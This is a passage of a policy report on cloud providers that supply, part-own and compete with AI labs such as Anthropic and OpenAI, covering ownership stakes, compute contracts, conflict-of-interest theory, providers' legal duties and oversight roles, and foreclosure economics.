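# Cloud providers that supply, own and compete with AI labs: conflicts of interest and AI safety

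## Which companies supply, own and compete with the AI labs

AI labs are companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the largest labs that no bigger technology company owns outright. Both rent most of the computers they use. Their main suppliers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and, since 2026, SpaceX. Several of these suppliers have also bought shares in the labs, and most sell their own AI models to the same customers as the labs.

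In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic called the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

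These relationships matter for AI safety because a company that runs a lab's computers may learn of a safety problem there and has some power to act on it. Whether it would act against a customer that it partly owns and competes with depends a good deal on what it stands to gain or lose. This section therefore sets out the ownership stakes and obligations between the companies.

### Compute, and the three roles

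Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models. Training a model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model also uses chips every time a customer gives it a question or a task. A lab's need for chips therefore grows with its sales, whereas an ordinary software company can add a customer for almost nothing.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

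Even with enough money, an AI lab can't get new computing capacity quickly, because data centres take a long time to build and power. The industry measures them in gigawatts of electricity, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In its May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. It still ran short, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity after demand for Anthropic's products surprised the company. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

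A compute provider rents compute to others. A cloud provider is a compute provider that also sells general computing services such as storage and databases. The three biggest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A provider that supplies a lab earns rent from it. If the provider also holds shares in the lab, it gains when the lab becomes more valuable. If it sells a rival model, it may gain when the lab loses customers. In this report, a company has the triple role if it is a lab's compute supplier, shareholder and competitor at once.

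The table shows the main ties as of December 2026. The information on Anthropic comes largely from its prospectus, while the information on OpenAI comes from company announcements and is less certain.

| Provider | Lab | Stake | Compute commitment | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting; 23.6% if all its notes became shares | At least $110.0bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
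| Google | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $1.0bn of shares bought at the listing; up to $5bn pledged in 2025 | At least $47.2bn, to June 2033 | MAI |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | None known | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029, with early exits | Grok |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds | $250bn | MAI |
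| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50bn pledged in February 2026, $15bn of it up front | About $138bn | Nova |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30bn pledged in February 2026 | Sells chips, largely through cloud providers | Nemotron open models; no leading frontier model |

Amazon and Google are the companies that most fully combine the roles of supplier, part-owner and competitor to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon each have all three roles towards both Anthropic and OpenAI, though Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is small. The two labs are each other's closest rivals, yet they share cloud suppliers and shareholders.

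### What Amazon and Google own

At the listing price of $83 a share, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, by Lichtenberg's figures. Their percentage stakes refer to the 13.2 billion existing shares, which were worth about $1.10 trillion, so they can't be applied to the widely reported valuation of $1.5 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the larger valuation also counts shares that options, notes and other promises may yet create.

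Both companies hold non-voting shares, which carry a claim on profits and value but generally no votes, so neither has a say in proportion to its money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before a listing, describes the share classes. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, have the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T and elects a majority of the board.

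So Amazon can't vote out a director over a safety decision or anything else. If it sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares. The lack of votes also affects disclosure, because Anthropic's filing defines its principal holders and related parties by their voting securities. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the biggest relationships in the filing therefore fall outside the sections meant to show related parties.

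The financing agreements also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, according to Zinner, so the caps give Anthropic little protection from an investor that wants a larger stake.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, although it chose not to waive its 12% cap for the listing, because the cap applies to the conversion of its notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each. Notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest will convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported the stakes projected in an earlier filing; the final price and a larger offering account for the small change.

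The most likely explanation for the gap is that the cap applies to a wider count of shares than the published percentage does. Without the newly converted notes, Amazon's other shares already came to about 12.4% of those outstanding. If the cap applied to outstanding shares, no notes could have converted, but some did. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of a total of about 16.1 billion, which falls between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors gets by adding every further share the prospectus lists. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a term quoted from the contract. Either way, Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic's share price is closer to that of a 23.6% owner than a 12% one.

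### What Anthropic owes

A minimum-spend commitment is a lab's promise to pay for a set amount of compute even if it uses less. Anthropic has made one to each of the three big cloud providers. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments.

Accounts of the Google commitment differ because the contract changed. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion, and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) uses that figure. A week later Anthropic filed an amended version with $121.3 billion. According to Sean, the companies signed the underlying deal in March and kept amending it through October, so the higher figure is the current one. The Microsoft minimum also rose, from $44.9 billion in the early versions to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus.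 An older press figure for Google was $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether it covered the same agreements.

The Google minimum also excludes a further purchase of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for that capacity, which Google and other companies will provide.

Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A fall in demand doesn't release Anthropic from paying, and on these terms neither does a decision to train less or to hold back a model for safety reasons. Across all its commitments, Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

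These commitments are small relative to the providers' revenue. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of each commitment at 4.1% of revenue for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. Amazon has more at stake as a shareholder in Anthropic than as its supplier. Before the listing, Amazon carried its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, about a third of its 2025 revenue and more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years.

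SpaceX, by contrast, supplies Anthropic and competes with it, but has no known stake in it and so no evident reason to care about its share price. SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and it rents Nvidia-based capacity to Anthropic through its subsidiary SpaceXAI. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all of the capacity is running, although either company can leave early on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of the deal at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX was not among the seven suppliers that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price.

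### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI had published no prospectus by mid-November 2026, and most of its compute contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which summarises a running tally of such deals. The tally is better for proportions than for exact sums. It lists $671.5 billion of contracts for Anthropic, whose November filing gives $895.4 billion for compute and infrastructure. For OpenAI it lists $730.4 billion, most of it with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle does not develop a frontier model.

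Microsoft was for years OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider. The two companies renegotiated their relationship in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. This did not give it control, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint the board. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute contracts. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The exclusivity was to last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had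 reached artificial general intelligence.

Microsoft and OpenAI ended most of their remaining exclusivity in April 2026. Under the amended terms they announced, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI releases new products first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, so Microsoft has a claim on OpenAI's sales as well as its profits. Microsoft can also build products on OpenAI's models while it develops its own.

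Amazon's deals with OpenAI came later. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025 and expanded it by $100 billion in February 2026, when Amazon pledged to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon was to invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion if certain conditions were met. The contract total of $138 billion is consistent with AIStockWire's tally of $248 billion for Amazon across OpenAI and Anthropic, of which Anthropic accounts for $110 billion.

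Nvidia's position differs because it designs the chips that most providers rent out. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI opened new data centres. It made a smaller, simpler investment in February 2026, contributing $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round. Nvidia also bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, which gave it a 0.9% stake. It publishes open models under the name Nemotron, but competing with the labs is a minor part of its business, and it would benefit if either lab grew.

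### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google can't vote their shares in Anthropic, so the shares alone give them very little influence over the company. Their influence comes mainly from the contracts that accompany the shares.

Amazon and Google have not yet paid Anthropic all the money they pledged. Amazon's spring agreement left $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in $5 billion steps as it reaches compute capacity milestones in its commercial agreements with Amazon. The amount remaining from Google is less clear. Fortune (2026) described $30 billion that depended on milestones. Zinner, working from the October prospectus, found $20 billion, to be reduced by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares at the listing, which it did. On either account, at least $10 billion should remain. Anthropic's access to Google's money depends partly on its revenue over the previous twelve months, and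 Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses the targets.

Such terms could affect safety, because a lab that delays a product to test it further will earn less that year and could also lose access to cheap finance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity figures in the contracts it filed, so outsiders can't judge how close it is to any threshold. But Anthropic says that it has always exceeded the revenue targets. It also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before a listing that raised another $81.3 billion. Having $10 billion deferred is not much of a threat to a company with that much money. It would have been a serious threat two years earlier, and could be again if growth stalls while the minimum payments are still due.

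Cloud providers seem to have more leverage over labs as suppliers than as investors, since money can't immediately produce a finished data centre. Anthropic has some protection because it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool, so it can shift some work when one supplier falls short. But it warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested." A provider could harm a lab without breaking a contract, by adding capacity slowly or offering the next generation of chips to someone else.

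The price Amazon paid hints at this bargaining power. In April 2026, the same month Anthropic signed its ten-year compute agreement with Amazon, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion at a $350 billion valuation. Other investors had paid at a $380 billion valuation in February and had since made offers at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). It's hard to know how much of the discount was given in return for computing capacity and how much reflected older understandings between the two companies, but an investor offering only money would probably not have got it.

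Many customers buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest to Anthropic. These resales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the arrangement lets the providers see its prices and commercial terms. That information is useful to Google and Amazon, which sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, to the same buyers. Competitors also hold a good part of Anthropic's income before Anthropic receives it. If the Anthropic notes that Amazon holds reach maturity without converting, Amazon can choose to recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain of their commercial agreements.

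Providers with large holdings in AI labs also depend on those labs. Lichtenberg reports that the rising value of Amazon's stakes in private companies added $62.9 billion to its books between January and September 2026, and that Anthropic accounted for most of the gain. If Amazon denied Anthropic the chips it needs or steered customers away from Claude, it would damage one of its own most valuable assets.

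## What a conflict of interest is, and what safety duties a cloud provider has

Anthropic used "conflicts of interest" in its prospectus in the everyday sense, to mean that a company has competing interests. Siegler used it the same way in *Conflicts & Interests in AI*, when Amazon was in talks to invest in OpenAI, and said that AI investors had more or less stopped worrying about such conflicts. Amazon has a conflict of interest in this sense because it has backed two labs that compete with each other and with its own Nova models.

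Philosophers and lawyers usually define a conflict of interest more narrowly, as something that can arise only when someone has to make a judgement on another's behalf. Whether a cloud provider can have one therefore depends on whether it has a duty to judge a lab's safety on someone else's behalf. Without that duty, it may have very mixed motives but no conflict of interest in this stricter sense.

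### What counts as a conflict of interest

Under the standard philosophical definition, which comes from Michael Davis, a person or company has a conflict of interest if a relationship requires them to exercise judgement for another party and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgement.

Medical ethics has a very similar definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a "secondary interest" will unduly influence judgements about a "primary interest". It builds on Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Thompson's examples of a primary interest are a patient's welfare and the validity of research, and the example of a secondary interest is financial gain (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest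 in Biomedical Research*, 2003). If a cloud provider had to judge whether a lab's model was safe, the primary interest would be public safety. The secondary interests would be the rent the lab pays, the value of the provider's shares in the lab and the sales of the provider's own models. These interests are not wrong in themselves and are a problem only when they influence the decision more than they should.

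Not everyone agrees that a conflict of interest has to involve judgement. Carson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, defines it by official duties that a competing interest makes harder to carry out, and counts a wish to thwart a third party as well as a wish to gain. Suppose a law required providers to report every training run above a certain size. That takes counting more than judgement, so Davis's definition would hardly apply, yet a provider might still be tempted to leave out its own partner's run. Carson suspects that Davis would call a similar case a breach of loyalty, and replies that a conflict of interest caused the breach. Villarán (2020), in *Conflicts of Interest*, sorts the rival definitions by how broadly they read "interest" and "duty", and Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, finds that a clear definition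 "remains elusive". The dispute makes little difference to the harder safety questions, such as whether an odd test result is serious enough to report, because those require judgement whichever definition is used.

Ordinary rivalry isn't a conflict of interest. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete for customers, but nobody relies on either company to rate the other's product impartially. If a regulator asked Google to certify that Claude was safe, that rivalry would become a serious secondary interest.

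Self-dealing is something a person does, whereas a conflict of interest is a situation they are in. A trustee who buys trust property cheaply is self-dealing, but the conflict already existed in the position that made the purchase tempting. In a passage that Carson quotes, Davis makes the same distinction for bribes, saying that the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest, but the bribe itself creates something worse, disloyalty or even a crime. A provider would be self-dealing if it used a safety complaint as a pretext to take a lab's customers, but not if it merely stood to gain from an honest complaint.

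A conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, because by the National Academies' definition it exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect. People accused of a conflict often ask others to judge their decisions instead of their finances. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision, especially an institution's, and that experts may be able to assess the decision itself only after the damage has occurred. Many decisions also have decent reasons on each side. Cloud providers' decisions can be hard to judge for the same reasons, and outsiders may not even know about them. If Amazon saw a worrying result from one of Anthropic's models and decided that it wasn't worth reporting, hardly anyone outside the two companies would know there was a decision to examine.

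The direction of a bias can be hard to predict. Davis, in *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, considers an engineer who sits on a committee awarding research grants while applying for one. The engineer may mark down competing proposals without meaning to, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and mark them too generously. Either way, the engineer's judgement becomes less reliable. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, instead make a consistent direction of bias one of their tests for a conflict of interest. They point to industry-funded research, whose results systematically favour the sponsor. They have evidence, while Davis's case is hypothetical, but that evidence mostly concerns people with one financial stake. A provider that supplies, owns and competes with AI labs has stakes that pull in opposite directions,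 so their combined effect might be unpredictable even if the effect of each is predictable.

Another of Bero and Grundy's tests is whether someone could, at least in theory, eliminate the conflict. Amazon could sell its Anthropic shares, but it couldn't remain Anthropic's supplier without taking its money. The philosopher Michael Bayles, also quoted by Carson, thought that every paid professional has a conflict of this kind with the client, because any method of payment rewards doing too much or too little. So even Oracle, which has no frontier model of its own, would not be a disinterested judge of its customer OpenAI.

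Davis accepts that people may sometimes take on a task despite a conflict of interest, as long as they warn whoever they are working for, who can then take precautions or find someone else. This is harder when the judgement is made on the public's behalf. Anthropic blacked out key terms in the contracts it filed, and few other companies could supply it.

### What the law requires of providers

Compute providers already have some legal duties to the public. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists laws on terrorist content, data protection and child sexual abuse material, the last of which providers must detect and report. None of these laws requires a provider to judge whether a customer's AI model is dangerous. Two American proposals from 2024 would have brought providers directly into AI regulation, but both stalled.

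In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", the trade term for renting out computing capacity (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*). The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the main duties in *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

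The proposal was based on Executive Order 13984 of 2021, on cyberattacks, and Executive Order 14110 of 2023, on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised.

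Even if the rule were in force, it would not cover the relationships most relevant to this report, because Anthropic and OpenAI are American. Heim and colleagues pointed out this gap at the time. Order 14110 left American developers to report their own large training runs and specified no way to verify the reports.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered American customers too. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning machines that can train AI, share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Operators would have needed written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Among other things, they would have had to assess whether a prospective customer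 intended to train such a model. A cluster at the lower limit could reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days at its theoretical top speed, or in about five weeks at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume for a large training run.

An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, written for the California Assembly, describes a further requirement that operators be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. But the bill mostly left the assessment of danger to the developer, whose compliance an outside auditor would check, while the operator's questions were about size and intent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he noted that the bill covered companies "providing the computing power" as well as developers.

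A summary of California's next AI safety law, SB 53, lists duties for the companies that develop the most advanced models and none for the companies that host them (California Legislature, 2025). The law also requires the state to create a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, so a cloud provider may report a lab but doesn't have to. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a company's "affiliates" by control, so Amazon and Google probably don't count as affiliates of Anthropic, since their shares don't carry votes.

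New York's RAISE Act also regulates large developers. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", which it defines as companies that develop a model, or commission one, and put it on the market under their own name. A company that only rents out chips is not a provider under the Act. Laws like these cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the models they make themselves. Google could therefore have to report an incident involving Gemini but not the same kind of incident involving a Claude model running on Google's chips.

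### Contracts and public promises

Cloud contracts usually include acceptable-use terms, which forbid customers to use the service for illegal or harmful purposes and let the provider suspend those who do. These terms don't normally oblige the provider to act, and a member of the public harmed by a lab's model usually couldn't enforce them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add AI safety rules to their terms without waiting for governments, in which case the provider would choose both the rules and when to enforce them.

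A cloud provider's clearest contractual duty can conflict with safety. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the system working or the law compels them. A provider that found evidence of danger in a lab's data might therefore owe the lab secrecy and, at least morally, owe the public a warning. The National Academies call this a conflict of obligation. Their example is a patient with a contagious disease, where the duty of confidentiality conflicts with the duty to protect other people, and either could reasonably come first. A provider would still face this conflict if it sold its shares in the lab. But a provider that kept quiet to protect its investment could also use confidentiality as a respectable excuse.

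Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023, but they signed as AI developers and the commitments were mainly about their own models. Microsoft also argued that year for identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Public statements like these rarely create a duty that a court would enforce, but they can create a conflict of interest, because the first item on Bero and Grundy's checklist is whether others rely on someone's decisions. If a provider says that it vets the models it sells, and customers or regulators check less as a result, it is making a judgement on their behalf. This kind of reliance currently seems the most likely way for a cloud provider to acquire a conflict of interest in the strict sense.

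### The proposal to make providers intermediary regulators

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do a good deal more, acting as go-betweens for governments and AI labs. Banks play a similar role when they verify identities and act against illicit payments, as do airlines when they check passengers and deny boarding. Governments can't easily see what happens inside AI labs and often depend on what the labs report about themselves. Compute providers could help because there are few of them, each typically serves several AI firms, and they can identify the relevant customers by how much computing they use.

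Under this scheme a provider would help guard a lab's models against theft. It would keep records of who used how much compute, which investigators could consult after an accident. It would check what a lab declared against what the machines were doing. For example, a lab that claimed to be training several small models might have to show that it wasn't training one large model that it was legally required to report. The provider would also help enforce the rules by refusing compute to a lab without the right approval, slowing a suspicious job while someone looked into it, or cutting off the customer.

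If the government sets clear rules, a provider can do much of this with little judgement about safety. It would need judgement to decide whether a discrepancy is suspicious enough to report or a job is worrying enough to slow down. It would then have a duty to the public and, if it owned part of the lab, a conflict of interest by any of the definitions above.

Heim and colleagues recognise that someone would have to regulate providers too, since they choose their own customers and set their own prices. They warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the lab are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress. Their examples are Google, which builds data centres for its own models, and the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They call for more outside scrutiny and reporting in such cases,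 and suggest a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they want rules to ensure that providers and customers are independent enough of each other. Governments could tie these rules to operating licences or access to advanced chips. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion.

Heim and colleagues treat close partnerships as cases that need additional steps, but by December 2026 nearly the whole field consists of such partnerships. They limit their scheme to the few customers with frontier-scale compute, which is partly why they expect it to have little effect on competition. But those are the customers the providers have invested in.

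A provider with its own models could also use its new powers against a rival, perhaps by demanding more evidence than it needed or slowing a job with little justification. Heim and colleagues touch on this when they mention the limits that some industries place on platform owners who compete on their own platforms. Their warning about incentives, though, is about collusion between companies that want the same thing.

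### What a provider can see

How well a provider could judge a lab's safety depends on what it can observe. A provider that rents out chips can learn a lot about the size of a job but very little about its content. The table follows Heim and colleagues' 2024 account, which drew on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
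|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | The provider doesn't normally see it |

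A provider can use billing records alone to estimate how much computing a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use and a typical utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues calculate that about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, would reach the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The estimate is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have split the time among many jobs.

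A computing job's pattern of activity gives some idea of what kind of job it is. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, moves data among them in characteristic ways and exchanges little with the internet. Researchers used a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre to build software that classified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial data centre, because researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

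A lab can also spread its work across several providers, as Anthropic already does for commercial reasons, and each provider then sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total, and share some information with one another in a way that protects privacy. In Anthropic's case, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be sharing information about a company they all compete with.

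None of these measurements shows whether a model is dangerous. Power use and network traffic don't reveal what data the lab used, what the model can do or whether the lab ran the safety tests it promised. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may sit on the provider's machines, but access controls, encryption and contract terms are meant to keep its staff from reading them. A provider can therefore close a customer's account much more easily than it can stop one particular model.

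Confidential computing might narrow the gap. It uses a protected area of a chip to prove certain facts about a computing job without revealing the rest, so a lab could show that it had run a given safety test while keeping its model secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

A provider can learn much more about a lab's model by reselling it, because its staff can then question the model and test its safeguards without seeing the lab's code. If the provider runs the service itself, its customers' prompts and the model's replies also pass through its systems, though its terms with those customers may limit what it can keep or read. The provider may also receive complaints and notice patterns of misuse across many businesses. Heim and colleagues left ready-made models out of their definition of compute provision, so their account understates what Amazon,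 Google and Microsoft can learn about Claude, which all three resell.

A reseller still can't see how the lab trained the model, and reselling it reveals nothing about models the lab hasn't released to the reseller. The reseller's tests may also miss a failure that appears only in conditions nobody thought to try. Any other customer could run many of the same tests, but few have as much reason to as a company that sells a competing model. Testing Claude for weaknesses helps Amazon compare it with Nova and Google compare it with Gemini, so both have a commercial motive to test it even if they have no safety duty.

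## When a supplier gains by shutting out a rival

A cloud provider with its own model could try to weaken a rival lab by withholding chips. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies or degrades a rival's access to an input or to customers so that the rival competes less well. They have argued since the 1950s about when foreclosure is profitable, and many think it is profitable less often than it appears. This matters for safety because a provider that would profit from a lab's absence has a reason to exaggerate a safety complaint about the lab, while one that would lose billions has a reason to play it down.

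### Why a monopolist may prefer to serve its rival

The sceptical argument comes from the Chicago school of antitrust, and Robert Bork popularised it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Suppose one provider controls all the compute, and customers will pay $100 for some AI task. The compute costs the provider $40 to supply. A lab can use that compute to complete the task for another $20, while the provider's own, less efficient model team needs $30.

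If the provider serves the customer itself, it makes $30. If it sells the compute to the lab for just under $80, it makes almost $40 and the lab still breaks even. The provider earns more by keeping its rival in business, because it can already take all the available profit through the price of compute and can't collect it again by taking over the lab's market. If the provider's own team were more efficient, the provider would stop supplying the lab, but then customers would have no reason to object.

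This argument depends on several assumptions. The provider must be the only source of compute, and no regulator or existing contract can limit what it charges. Buyers must be able to see one another's terms, or at least trust the provider to keep to those terms. Labs must be unable to use less compute when its price rises. The market must also stay as it is, with no lab growing into a rival supplier of compute. Few of these assumptions hold in the AI industry, where several providers compete and contracts run for up to ten years. Most replies to the Chicago argument consist of dropping one assumption and examining what changes.

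### How exclusion can pay after all

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop dropped the assumption that one company already controls the input. A company can acquire power over its rivals by tying up enough of a scarce input, or by paying suppliers not to serve them. Rivals that have to pay more for what remains will charge their own customers more, and the excluding company can then raise its prices too, even if no rival goes bankrupt. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore ask whether the conduct raises rivals' costs and, if so, whether it gives the company power over prices.

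The company can outbid its rivals for the input because it would gain the larger profits of a less competitive market, while they would be protecting the modest profits of a competitive one. Customers would lose most from the exclusion, but they don't take part in the bidding. A cloud provider could shut out rivals in this way by reserving most of next year's advanced chips for its own models, without refusing to supply anyone.

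*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Salop, also assumes more than one supplier. Two suppliers sell the same input to two competing customers, and competition between the suppliers keeps the price low. One supplier then merges with one of the customers and stops selling to the other. That customer can now buy only from the remaining supplier, which raises its price. The merged company gains because its rival now pays more for the input.

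Critics of the model objected that the merged company would be tempted to return to the market and undercut the remaining supplier, which would bring the price down again. The theory therefore works only if something keeps the company from returning. In AI, a lack of spare computing capacity might do that. If Google filled its chips with work for Gemini, it would have none left to offer at a discount.

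Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), showed that even a monopolist may want to exclude some buyers if buyers can't see one another's contracts. Suppose a cloud provider has a monopoly on compute, the price of an AI answer is $100 minus the number sold, and there are no costs. Total revenue is highest, at $2,500, when 50 answers are sold at $50 each, so the provider offers two labs enough compute for 25 answers each. But once one lab has signed, the provider can make more by secretly selling extra compute to the other. Both labs expect this and refuse to pay as much. In the standard version of the model, each lab sells about 33 answers at about $33, and total revenue falls to $2,222. With nine labs, it would be $900.

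The provider can solve this problem by supplying only its own model team, which has no reason to fear a secret deal. Patrick Rey and Tirole stress in *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007) that this exclusion restores a monopoly profit that competition among the buyers had eroded. Bork was right that there is only one such profit, but a provider may have to shut out its customers to get it. Hart and Tirole also considered a case in which a customer merges with a supplier so that the supplier's scarce output goes to that customer and not to its competitors.

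*The Strategic Use of Tying* (Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, 2002) describes a company that excludes a rival from a neighbouring market because the rival might otherwise enter the company's main market later. An AI lab that grows rich enough can build its own data centres and rent out spare capacity, in competition with its cloud provider. On this view, the provider could have a reason to hold the lab back even if doing so won no customers for the provider's own AI model.

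### Owning part of the rival

All these models assume that a company owns another either outright or not at all. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Salop distinguished the financial interest (a claim on profits) that a shareholding can bring from the control it can give over decisions.

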